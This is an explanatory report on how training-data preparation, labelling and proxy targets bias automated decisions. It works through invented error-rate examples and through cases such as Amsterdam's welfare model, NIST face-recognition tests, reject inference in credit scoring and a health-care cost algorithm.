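# How the preparation of training data and the choice of learning method bias AI decisions

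## Data conditioning and what bias means

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, which patients need extra care or which benefit applications need closer review. A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that software fits to past cases to estimate answers for new ones. People choose which past cases to collect, what to count as the right answer, what to do with faulty records and which fitting method to use. Any of these choices can cause the model to make more errors for women than for men, for example, or for one hospital's patients than for another's. Researchers usually study such differences under the name algorithmic bias. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, defines the term broadly to include "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" results.

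### From raw records to a decision

Data conditioning here means all the work that turns raw records into training data: merging, labelling, cleaning, filling gaps, filtering and rebalancing. In *AI Enabling Technologies*, a survey from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Gadepally, Goodwin and colleagues (2019) place it between the sources of raw data and the algorithms. They include finding and linking datasets, detecting outliers and attaching labels among its tasks. They also include choosing a suitable algorithm, but that choice is better treated separately because it affects decisions in a different way. By some accounts, they write, data conditioning takes nearly 80% of the time spent developing an application. That figure is second-hand, and it doesn't measure how much conditioning influences the result.

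Much of data conditioning looks innocuous. In one of the survey's examples, someone enters a height in inches into a field meant for feet, so the dataset lists a person as 60 feet tall. A rule that rejects heights above eight feet catches the mistake. Labelling involves more judgement. A label is the recorded answer that the model has to predict, and often a person supplies it. If one person labels all the images and has trouble telling certain colours apart, the model will learn from that person's errors.

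Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation, tested it on real applicants in 2023 and no longer uses it. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, lists the records the model used: home address and housing situation from the population register, and earlier benefits, assets and income from the city's own files. The city took its labels from past investigations, in which staff had judged whether an application was worth investigating. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code.

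Each application then has to become a row of comparable values. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) illustrates this step with an imaginary loan model. The developers estimate missing credit histories from the values they do have, combine medical specialities into the single occupation "physician", and rescale income to a range of 0 to 1. They also split the rows. Of 1,000 people, 600 might be used for training, 100 for comparing candidate models and 300 for the final test.

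Each row of Amsterdam's training data had 15 inputs. The city used this data to train an explainable boosting machine, a type of model designed to let people see how it arrives at its output. The model gave each new application a risk score, and any application that scored above the threshold of 0.56 was flagged for possible investigation. One employee then checked whether the application merited investigation, a second investigated, and a third decided whether to grant the benefit. Flagged applicants could still receive the benefit, but investigators could ask for their bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes.

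### Three meanings of bias

People who call an AI system biased may mean different things. Danks and London (2017) argued in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that this hampers debate. They proposed a neutral definition of bias as deviation from a standard, which requires anyone who alleges bias to name the standard.

In statistics, an estimation method is biased if its estimates differ from the true value on average, for instance if it tends to put the risk of default at 12% when 10% of borrowers default. This definition does not involve groups, and statisticians sometimes accept such a bias on purpose because the estimates then vary less from one small sample to the next. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) extends the term to data, using "statistical bias" for a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently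 is.

A second meaning of bias is a difference between groups. In the American figures that Danks and London quote, women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both shares differ from women's share of the general population, but neither alone shows that anyone has been wronged.

The third meaning of bias is an unjust difference, which a person needs a moral or legal standard to identify. Bias in this sense can occur without bias in the other two, and vice versa. Mitchell and colleagues imagine that someone could measure crime perfectly. The data would have no statistical bias, but they would still reflect objectionable social structures, including the way the law defines crime. Danks and London describe the reverse case, in which developers of a model for allocating healthcare might deliberately introduce statistical bias by training it on data that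 differ from the present population, so as not to preserve an unjust status quo.

Birhane reports that Black feminist scholars and scholars of science and technology find the term "algorithmic bias" too abstract, because it makes racism or ableism palatable and makes harm look like an accidental side effect. This is a serious objection to using the word "bias" at all, and it is strongest where a gap in error rates is treated as the whole moral question.

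To avoid some of the confusion, this report uses the narrower term "operational bias" for a systematic difference in how a system in use errs or decides, either between groups of people or between conditions. Whether the difference is unjust is a separate question that has to be argued on other grounds. The conditions need not be demographic. Danks and London give the examples of a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh, which picks up local driving customs, and a medical system moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic. Cameras differ in frame rate, compression and colour processing, so a video classifier may do well on footage from one and badly on footage from another. The same could happen with two makes of hospital scanner.

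### Counting the errors

To find operational bias, analysts compare the system's decisions with the facts, one group at a time. They usually use a confusion matrix, a table that sorts cases by decision and outcome. In an invented example, a system screens 1,000 benefit applications from each of two groups, A and B. Suppose, unrealistically, that investigators then check all 2,000 and establish which contain a serious mistake.

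| | A: mistake | A: no mistake | B: mistake | B: no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 160 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 40 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 200 | 800 |

Flagged applications with a mistake are true positives (TP), and those without one are false positives (FP). Unflagged applications with a mistake are false negatives (FN), and those without one are true negatives (TN). All the common measures are calculated from these four counts.

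| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate: share with a mistake | (TP + FN) / everyone | 10% | 20% |
| Selection rate: share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 15% | 32% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate / highest group's selection rate | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 20% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 40% | 20% |
| Precision: share of flags that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 40% | 50% |
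| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | FP / (TP + FP) | 60% | 50% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 9% | 16% |

Which group the system treats worse depends on how error is measured. An applicant who made no mistake is twice as likely to be investigated in group B as in group A, and group B also has the larger false positive share. But the false discovery rate, the share of flagged applicants who made no mistake, is 60% in group A and 50% in group B, so by that measure group A faces more groundless suspicion. Each group has 40 false negatives, but the false negative rate is half as high in group B because its applicants made twice as many mistakes. A false negative in benefit screening spares the applicant an investigation, whereas in disease screening it would be the error that patients fear most.

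The false positive rate and the false discovery rate both count wrong flags, but the first divides them by everyone whose true outcome is negative and the second by everyone flagged. The two rates are easy to confuse. Even the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* defines the false positive rate as wrong flags out of all flags, which is usually called the false discovery rate. Mitchell and colleagues link rates based on the true outcome to the people being assessed, and rates based on the decision to the decision-maker, who knows the prediction but not yet the outcome. The meaning of a low impact ratio depends on what people are selected for, since it is unfavorable to a group if they are selected for job interviews but favorable if they are selected for investigation.

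The measures also give conflicting results on real data. For Amsterdam's first model, Lighthouse Reports calculated a false positive rate of 43.88% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% for Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, at 39.60% against 33.33%. When base rates differ, no imperfect model can make all of these rates equal across groups at once.

Calibration is a test of scores before anyone applies a threshold to them. A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who have a given score, the share for whom the outcome is true equals that score. For example, 30% of the applications scored 0.3 should contain a mistake in both group A and group B. A well-calibrated score can still lead to unequal false positive rates.

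Every measure in the table except the selection rate and the impact ratio treats the recorded outcome as the truth. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers of models that estimate whether a defendant will commit a crime usually have to use re-arrest as a substitute. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, that group will look more criminal in the data, and the error rates will be distorted too. An audit can therefore go wrong for the same reason as the model, and a gap in the table is not enough to identify its cause.

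### Why "biased data" is too coarse a diagnosis

Suresh and Guttag sort the possible causes by the stage at which they arise. Their 2021 scheme has seven sources of harm.

| Source | How it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Accurate data reflect a world that already contains the problem | Numerical representations of words, learned from large bodies of text, tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
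| Representation bias | The training sample holds too few cases of some kind | Pregnant people are perhaps 5% of a medical dataset on adults aged 18 to 40 |
| Measurement bias | The recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one, or a worse one for some groups | Managers watch one factory site more closely, so it shows more errors |
| Aggregation bias | One model covers groups for whom the same input means different things | A general language tool reads a local rapper's lyrics as aggression |
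| Learning bias | The training method widens a gap in performance | Shrinking a model to save computing costs it most accuracy on rare kinds of case |
| Evaluation bias | The test data do not represent the people to whom the system will be applied | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two standard sets of face images |
| Deployment bias | People use the system for something other than its purpose | Courts use a forecast of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

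The categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge, and one system can have several of these problems. The categories are useful because they suggest how to fix a system. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) objected that "biased data" covers too many issues to help anyone develop a solution. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a story about two colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which improves. Her co-worker has a model that rates job applicants from their CVs and seldom rates women as suitable. He also adds many more women to the data, but the results don't change.

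Both could have said that their data were biased, but the same remedy worked for only one of them. Some notation helps show why. Let *X* be the facts about people that matter to the prediction and *Y* the outcome of real interest, such as whether a candidate would do the job well. A sampling process *s* determines which people enter the dataset. Two measurement processes, *r* and *t*, turn the real quantities into recorded ones, *X′* = *r*(*X*) and *Y′* = *t*(*Y*). Training then produces a function *f* that predicts *Y′* from *X′*, without access to *Y*. Collecting more cases changes *s* but not *r* or *t*. This helped the medical researcher because her problem was in *s*, where she had too few women. The co-worker's problem was in *t* because his labels were ratings by people, and if those people mark women down, adding more women to the dataset also adds more unfair ratings.

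A better label will not make up for a group that is nearly absent from the sample. Historical bias is present in *X* and *Y* themselves, so a larger sample of the same world reproduces it, although a deliberately uneven sample may counteract it.

Learning, evaluation and deployment bias can arise after the training data are complete. Learning bias is the only one of the three missing from the 2019 version of the scheme, which had six sources. Standards bodies now also distinguish bias in data from bias that arises elsewhere. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), an international technical report, treats data bias in one chapter and bias from engineering decisions, such as the selection and tuning of the algorithm, in another. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (November 2026), a draft European standard, covers bias from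 both data and algorithm design choices.

Research on speaker recognition shows how easily blaming the training data can end an inquiry. Hutiri and Ding (2022), in *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition*, recall a 2013 competition for systems that verify people by their voice. All 12 entries did worse on women, with an error rate 49.35% higher on average, and researchers attributed the gap solely to a training set with two men for every woman. Hutiri and Ding applied the seven-source scheme to a later, popular benchmark, the VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge, and found bias at every stage of development, with female speakers and speakers from outside the United States worst affected. The training set was 61% male, which may well explain part of the disparity. But they also traced bias to the learning mechanisms, the evaluation practices and the processing of scores after training, none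 of which would change if more female speakers were recruited.

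## Collection: who enters the training data

A training set can under-represent a group, which means it includes too few people from that group for a model to learn the pattern that applies to them. Collecting more examples from the group often fixes this. A training set can also have selection bias, where it includes only people whom an earlier decision let through or singled out, such as borrowers whom a bank approved. Collecting more examples through the same process leaves this bias in place.

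### Too few examples of a group

If a dataset holds 1,000 medical records, 950 from a majority group and 50 from a minority group, and 20% of the people in each group have some illness, an estimate of that share will typically be off by chance by about 1.3 percentage points for the majority and 5.7 for the minority. A model also has to estimate relationships such as how the risk changes with age or blood pressure, and 50 records quickly become too few to do this reliably. Training adds to the problem because it usually minimises the average error across all records, and cutting the minority's error rate by ten percentage points lowers that average by only half a point.

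In the 2019 version of their scheme, Suresh and Guttag describe selection bias as a divergence between the distribution of the training data and the true distribution. They point out that a group making up 5% of the population can fare badly even when the two distributions match. Developers may therefore have to over-sample such a group.

Many samples don't mirror the population either. A dataset collected through a smartphone app will include few older and poorer people. ImageNet is a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, of which about 45% came from the United States, 2.1% from India and 1% from China. A classifier trained on it recognised several categories, including "bridegroom", less accurately in images from countries such as India and Pakistan than in images from North America and Western Europe.

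### Face recognition since Gender Shades

The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Error rates reached nearly 35% for dark-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for light-skinned men. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns* (2021) objects that people cite the 35% as a finding about face recognition, which is the separate task of deciding whether two photos show the same person. The association represents companies that sell the technology, but it is right that the tasks differ. Buolamwini and Gebru also did not have the vendors' training data, so they found a gap in accuracy but did not prove that under-representation had caused it.

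For face matching, the main evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests algorithms submitted by developers. An algorithm gives each pair of photos a similarity score, and a pair that reaches the threshold counts as a match. The false positive rate, also called the false match rate, is the share of pairs showing two different people that count as matches. The false negative rate is the share of pairs showing the same person that don't. In 2019 NIST found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by factors below 3.

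Large gaps remain. In *Face Recognition*, a talk given in June, NIST scientist Grother (2026) showed results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, using the same threshold worldwide.

| Country of birth of both men | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Poland | about 1 in 24,000 |
| Vietnam | about 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | about 1 in 1,550 |

Two Ghanaian men were thus about 15 times as likely as two Polish men to be mistaken for the same person. The size of the gap varies by algorithm, but Singal (2026) reported in September that the disparities persisted in NIST's latest results for one-to-one matching (*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

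The police and some shops use face recognition to compare one photo with a gallery of many people, and each person in the gallery adds another chance of a false match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a set of slides from December 2025, highlights a false positive rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for European women, and one about 19 times as high for West African women. It also highlights a result in which no group's rate was more than three times that of European women.

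The make-up of NIST's gallery explains some of this. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. East Asian women therefore had three times as many possible matches as Eastern European women, which would raise the East Asian rate, but hardly by a factor of 200. West African women also had a higher rate than Eastern European women, even though the gallery held fewer of them. NIST warns that the figures do not apply to other galleries.

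The training data's share of the gap is harder to establish. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* names under-representation as one possible cause of unequal false positives. If an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group, a fixed threshold will produce more false matches for that group, even when the photos are excellent. False negatives depend much more on photography. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and a camera not adjusted for very tall or short people will photograph their faces at an angle. Adding faces to the training set would not correct the lighting or the camera angle.

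The evidence for the role of training data is mostly indirect. Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar*, a 2021 trade article, reports that one leading algorithm falsely matched about 1 in 33,000 pairs of Europeans, 1 in 1,000 pairs of Nigerians and 1 in 500 pairs of Koreans. Other algorithms made fewer false matches, which the article suggests is a sign that different training data help. But developers also differ in their network designs and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

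The same difficulty arises when a vendor improves. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the false match rate for the German vendor Cognitec's worst-served group, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024. But Cognitec has also replaced the face-finding technology used in its older versions, so better training data may not explain the whole drop.

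The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* concludes that more balanced training data can reduce the gaps in performance between groups, but that developers are unlikely to eliminate them soon. Developers typically scrape millions of faces from the internet, so they cannot easily control or even determine how many belong to each group. It is also unclear which groups they should balance. Skin tone or facial structure may matter most, and Black Americans may differ from East Africans in both. Image quality may matter more than the number of people from each group, according to a 2019 study by researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and Notre Dame, described in Biometric Update's *Report indicates facial biometric accuracy improving but image quality could help further*.

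### People missing from the training data altogether

Some systems score groups of people whom their developers left out of the training data entirely. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) report this as one of four patterns in evaluations from the Global South, which they define as Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed systems there in ten years, although researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

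The clearest evidence for the pattern comes from a single audit of a child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country. The model used 280 variables from a dataset of 3.9 million children, and each month it produced lists of high-risk children for local offices to look at first. The developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents from both training and testing, but the system still scored these children. Because they were missing from the test data, the developers had no estimate of how often the system was wrong about them.

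Migrant children were probably scarce in the data as well, since many have no national identification number. The model classed children with national citizenship as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Foreign children may face less risk, though Galdon Clavell and Magaard think it more plausible that they face greater risk. Data that miss many of these children cannot show which is true.

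The auditing organisation Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it, so outsiders cannot check these findings. Eticas also published the review, which recommends that funders require and pay for more audits. Some of the review's other evidence is public. Three academic teams adapted the method of *Gender Shades* to India and found that commercial face and speech services that did well on Western benchmarks did much worse on Indian faces and voices.

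Eticas published its audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. It analysed 2,874 records from one hospital. Among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of the system's alerts for men were correct, compared with only 39.3% of those for women. The auditors could not judge the system's performance on minors because the dataset included only a handful of them. They advised the developer to monitor groups too small to model reliably or to exclude them. Excluding a group protects its members only if the system also stops scoring them, which did not happen in the child-welfare case.

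### Cases that an earlier decision picked out

Many institutions learn outcomes only for people they have already selected. Amsterdam's Smart Check learned from past investigations, the hiring-test company pymetrics used employers' current staff as its examples, and police records leave out offences that never came to police attention. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. A court wants to predict who would miss a hearing or commit another crime if released. A defendant kept in jail by a judge had no chance to do either, so the records cannot show what that person would have done.

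An invented example shows how much can depend on how such records are handled. Groups A and B each submit 1,000 benefit applications, and 70 in each group contain an error. Officials investigate 100 applications from A and 200 from B. Whoever prepares the training data must then either keep only the investigated applications or keep all of them and count the uninvestigated ones as error-free.

| | Group A | Group B |
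|---|---|---|
| Applications | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applications with an error | 70 | 70 |
| Investigated | 100 | 200 |
| Errors found | 35 | 63 |
| Error rate if only investigated cases stay in the data | 35% | 31.5% |
| Error rate if uninvestigated cases count as clean | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| True error rate | 7% | 7% |

Groups A and B are equally risky, but which one looks riskier depends on a routine choice in data conditioning. If only the investigated cases are kept, A looks slightly riskier than B. If the uninvestigated cases are kept too and counted as clean, B looks 1.8 times as risky as A.

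The reason becomes clear in symbols. Let *y* = 1 mean that an application contains an error, *x* the facts that the model uses, and *s* = 1 that officials selected the application for investigation. A model trained only on investigated cases learns P(*y* | *x*, *s* = 1), the chance of an error among cases like this one that officials chose to investigate. The office then uses the answer as if it were P(*y* | *x*), the chance among all such cases. Bayes' rule connects them:

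P(*y* = 1 | *x*, *s* = 1) = P(*y* = 1 | *x*) × P(*s* = 1 | *x*, *y* = 1) / P(*s* = 1 | *x*)

In the example, *x* is just the group. Officials investigated half of A's faulty applications but only a tenth of all its applications, so the formula gives 7% × 0.5 / 0.1 = 35%. For B it gives 7% × 0.9 / 0.2 = 31.5%. The distortion disappears only if officials are as likely to investigate a faulty application as any other application with the same *x*. Counting uninvestigated applications as clean multiplies the true rate by the share of errors that officials found, which was 50% in A and 90% in B, so the group they searched more thoroughly looks worse.

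The second choice resembles the notation in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), which studies what such data can reveal about an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. The paper writes the recorded outcome as *Y* = *ZY*\*, where *Y*\* is the true outcome and *Z* is 1 if someone observed it and 0 otherwise. An unobserved case is therefore recorded as 0 whatever the truth. This does no harm as long as *Z* stays in the dataset. If someone drops that column, an application that was examined and found clean looks the same as one that nobody examined.

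Even with *Z*, we can learn little about a whole group from the records alone. A's 900 uninvestigated applications could contain between 0 and 900 errors, so its true error rate is between 3.5% and 93.5%. B's is between 6.3% and 86.3%. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires an assumption or more data.

### Reject inference in lending

A bank finds out whether the applicants it approved repay their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have. Its repayment data therefore covers only people who looked safe when they applied. Lenders use reject inference to try to fill this gap by estimating how the rejected applicants would have behaved. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that the success of reject inference depends on why the outcomes are missing.

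If the lender decided using only attributes that the new model also has, the outcomes are "missing at random", even though the lender did not choose at random. The term means that among applicants with the same recorded attributes, those who would repay were no more likely to get a loan than those who would default. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, then needs no correction for the selection, but it may still have to extrapolate to kinds of applicant the lender never approved.

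If the lender also used information that the model lacks, the outcomes are "missing not at random". For example, an employee may reject an applicant with a good score because of a County Court Judgment (a British court order over an unpaid debt) that is not in the model's inputs. Approved applicants will then tend to be safer than rejected ones who look identical in the data. This can also happen when a new privacy rule stops a lender from using an attribute that its previous model relied on. Lenders can seldom tell whether their outcomes are missing not at random, because checking would require the missing information.

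Each method of reject inference makes its own assumption.

| Method | What the lender does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cutoff | Scores rejected applicants with a model trained on approved ones, and labels those beyond a cutoff as defaulters | The model also holds for rejected applicants |
| Reweighting | Gives more weight to approved applicants of kinds that are scarce among the approved | The recorded attributes explain the past decisions, and the lender approved some applicants of every kind |
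| Parcelling | Sorts rejected applicants into score bands and assumes a default rate for each, usually higher than among approved applicants | The lender guesses the extra risk correctly |
| Joint models of approval and repayment | Estimates both together, allowing for unrecorded influences on both | The unrecorded influences follow an assumed statistical distribution |

Suppose that self-employed people make up 20% of applicants but 5% of approved borrowers. Reweighting counts each self-employed borrower four times. If the lender approved no self-employed people, reweighting can't correct the imbalance, because the data contains no self-employed borrowers to count.

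Most studies have tested reject inference methods on approved borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues found this misleading because the test data come from the same selection as the training data. They had rare data on loans that a lender had approved at random, which showed how a sample of all applicants repaid. They also proposed a new method that labels only some rejected applicants and uses separate models for labelling and scoring. It did better than the alternatives they tried, yet they concluded that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve a credit model. Removing as much bias as possible can even make predictions less accurate because the corrections add noise.

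In one credit-scoring study, correcting how a model was evaluated brought larger gains than correcting how it was trained. Testing a model only on approved borrowers makes it look better than it is, because the riskiest applicants are absent. The study's method uses prior knowledge of how often rejected applicants would default to simulate their missing outcomes many times, then measures performance on approved and rejected applicants together. Using this method to decide what share of applicants to approve raised profit by about 8% in the study. The real loans in the study were micro-loans, so other lenders may gain more or less. A lender with poor prior knowledge could also be misled.

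*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small Malaysian businesses, used a model developed on approved applicants to score 264 rejected ones, without retraining it. The model rated none of them low-risk. The researchers concluded that the rejections reflected genuine credit risk, and that the result strengthened confidence in using the model for new applicants with little credit history. But nobody observed whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The result shows that the model's scores match the earlier decisions, which could also happen if both were wrong about the same people.

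Selective labels also make bias harder to measure. To calculate how often it rejects reliable borrowers in each group, a bank needs to know whether the people it rejected would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) calls it naive to calculate such measures from accepted people alone, and describes using a second model to predict the missing labels. Those predictions need the same kind of assumption as reject inference. Selection rates do not have this problem because they do not depend on outcomes. The paper also distinguishes labels that exist but stay hidden from labels that never exist. For example, an error in a benefit application exists whether or not anyone looks for it, but someone who never received a loan has no repayment record.

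### When more data helps

Adding examples from a group helps when the group is scarce in the data, its labels are sound and the new examples resemble the people the system will be used on. The gains shrink as the group grows. In the medical example, going from 50 minority records to 200 cuts the typical chance error from 5.7 percentage points to 2.8, and halving it again would take 800 records. Adding examples is easiest early on. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an assessment of a system that estimates coffee yields in Uganda from farmers' photographs. Its recommendations included rebalancing the number of women and men in the training data before the system went into wide use.

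Collecting more data in the same way does not correct selection bias. Suppose each group in the benefits example submitted 10,000 applications instead of 1,000, and officials chose cases in the same way. They would find 350 errors in 1,000 investigations in A and 630 in 2,000 in B. The rates would still be 35% and 31.5%, and the larger numbers would only make the false difference look more certain. More data also does not help when the labels are unfair, as with the job applicants whom raters had marked down, or when a badly adjusted camera causes the errors.

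Information about people whom the old rule would have passed over helps counter selection. In the benefits example, officials could investigate a random 100 of the remaining applications in each group, and would expect to find about four errors in A and one in B. Scaling those results up to all the uninvestigated applications and adding the errors already found would give an estimate close to the true total of 70 in each group. A sample of 100 gives only a rough answer, since one error more or less changes the estimate by nine in A and eight in B. The office would also have to investigate people it has no reason to suspect, just as a lender that approves loans at random has to accept some extra defaults.

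## Labels and proxies: what the model is told to predict

Investigating a random sample of applications fills in the missing outcomes, but those outcomes are only as reliable as the investigators' verdicts, which in Amsterdam were admittedly subjective. Other institutions have no record of the outcome they want to predict, so they train the model on something easier to measure, such as arrests in place of crimes or spending in place of illness. If this substitute is less accurate for one group than for another, a model can predict it very well and still be wrong about the actual outcome.

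### How an error in the label passes into the score

Let *Y* again be the outcome of real interest and *Y′* the recorded label, and call the difference between them *e*, so that *Y′* = *Y* + *e*. The usual training methods push the model's score towards the average label among people with the same inputs *x*:

*f*(*x*) = E[*Y′* | *x*] = E[*Y* | *x*] + E[*e* | *x*]

If the errors are random and average zero for every kind of person, the last term disappears, and with enough records the errors do little harm. But suppose the error averages zero in group A and −1 in group B. If the inputs reveal who belongs to B, the model will score people in B one unit too low.

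Developers usually test a model on labels from the same source. They compare *f*(*x*) with *Y′* and find an average difference of zero in both groups, because the model has learned the error. To see the problem, they would have to compare *f*(*x*) with *Y*, which they don't have. Software that searches for mislabelled records is unlikely to help, since it looks for labels that differ from those of similar cases, and here the similar cases share the error.

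In an invented example, a clinic wants to offer extra care to the patients with the most chronic conditions, and selects them with a model that predicts medical costs. Each condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in group A but only $1,500 in group B, whose members live further from a hospital and go less often. The groups are equally large and equally ill. Nobody's conditions or costs change from year to year, so a model that uses last year's cost to predict next year's is always correct. If the clinic admits everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000, patients in A need three conditions to qualify and patients in B need four.

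### The health-care cost algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in *Science* in October 2019, examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for care management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. Outsiders can rarely see how such products work, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, label and scores, as well as the patients' later health and costs.

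The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

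The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses is itself an imperfect label, because people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. But laboratory tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

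The algorithm accurately predicted cost, the label it was trained on. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The gap in illness arose because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their costs were lower for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers suggested other barriers to care, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

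The study's best-known result, that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which could not have been known in advance. When they trained new models on different labels, the effect was smaller, though still large. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) wrongly attributes the rise to 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

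| Label used in training | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The researchers trained all three models in the same way, without race as an input. Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. The change would help a hospital find its sickest patients but make it somewhat worse at finding its most expensive ones.

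Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identifies the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group. When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and confirmed the result. In that dataset, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the label, using one that combined health with cost, and this cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. At the time of publication, they hoped to build such improvements into a later version.

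Publicly, however, Optum called the researchers' conclusions "misleading", according to Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. The company said hospitals were meant to weigh the cost model alongside other information, especially the doctor's knowledge of the patient. But in the study's data, 19.2% of the patients the hospital enrolled were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score. Doctors had therefore corrected little of the bias, if any.

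New York's health and financial regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". The reply was accurate, but the regulators objected to using past spending to decide who needed care.

Some newer models predict outcomes other than cost. One at UC Davis Health in California predicts whether a patient will have an unplanned hospital stay or an emergency visit within 12 months. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) checked it on 114,311 patients. Black and Hispanic patients had roughly 14% higher odds of hospitalisation than white patients with the same predicted risk. Among patients who later had an unplanned hospital stay, the model's threshold for outreach still caught a larger share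 of Black patients (51%) than of white patients (39%) or Hispanic patients (35%). A hospital stay is probably a closer measure of illness than cost, but it still depends on who seeks care and who gets it.

Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias. The figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a US government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025). Such evaluations do not necessarily test whether the label is the right thing to predict. The cost algorithm would have passed a test of whether its cost predictions were equally accurate for Black and white patients. Ragnedda and Ruiu call it "competently predicting the wrong thing", and want auditors to establish who chose the target and what alternatives they considered.

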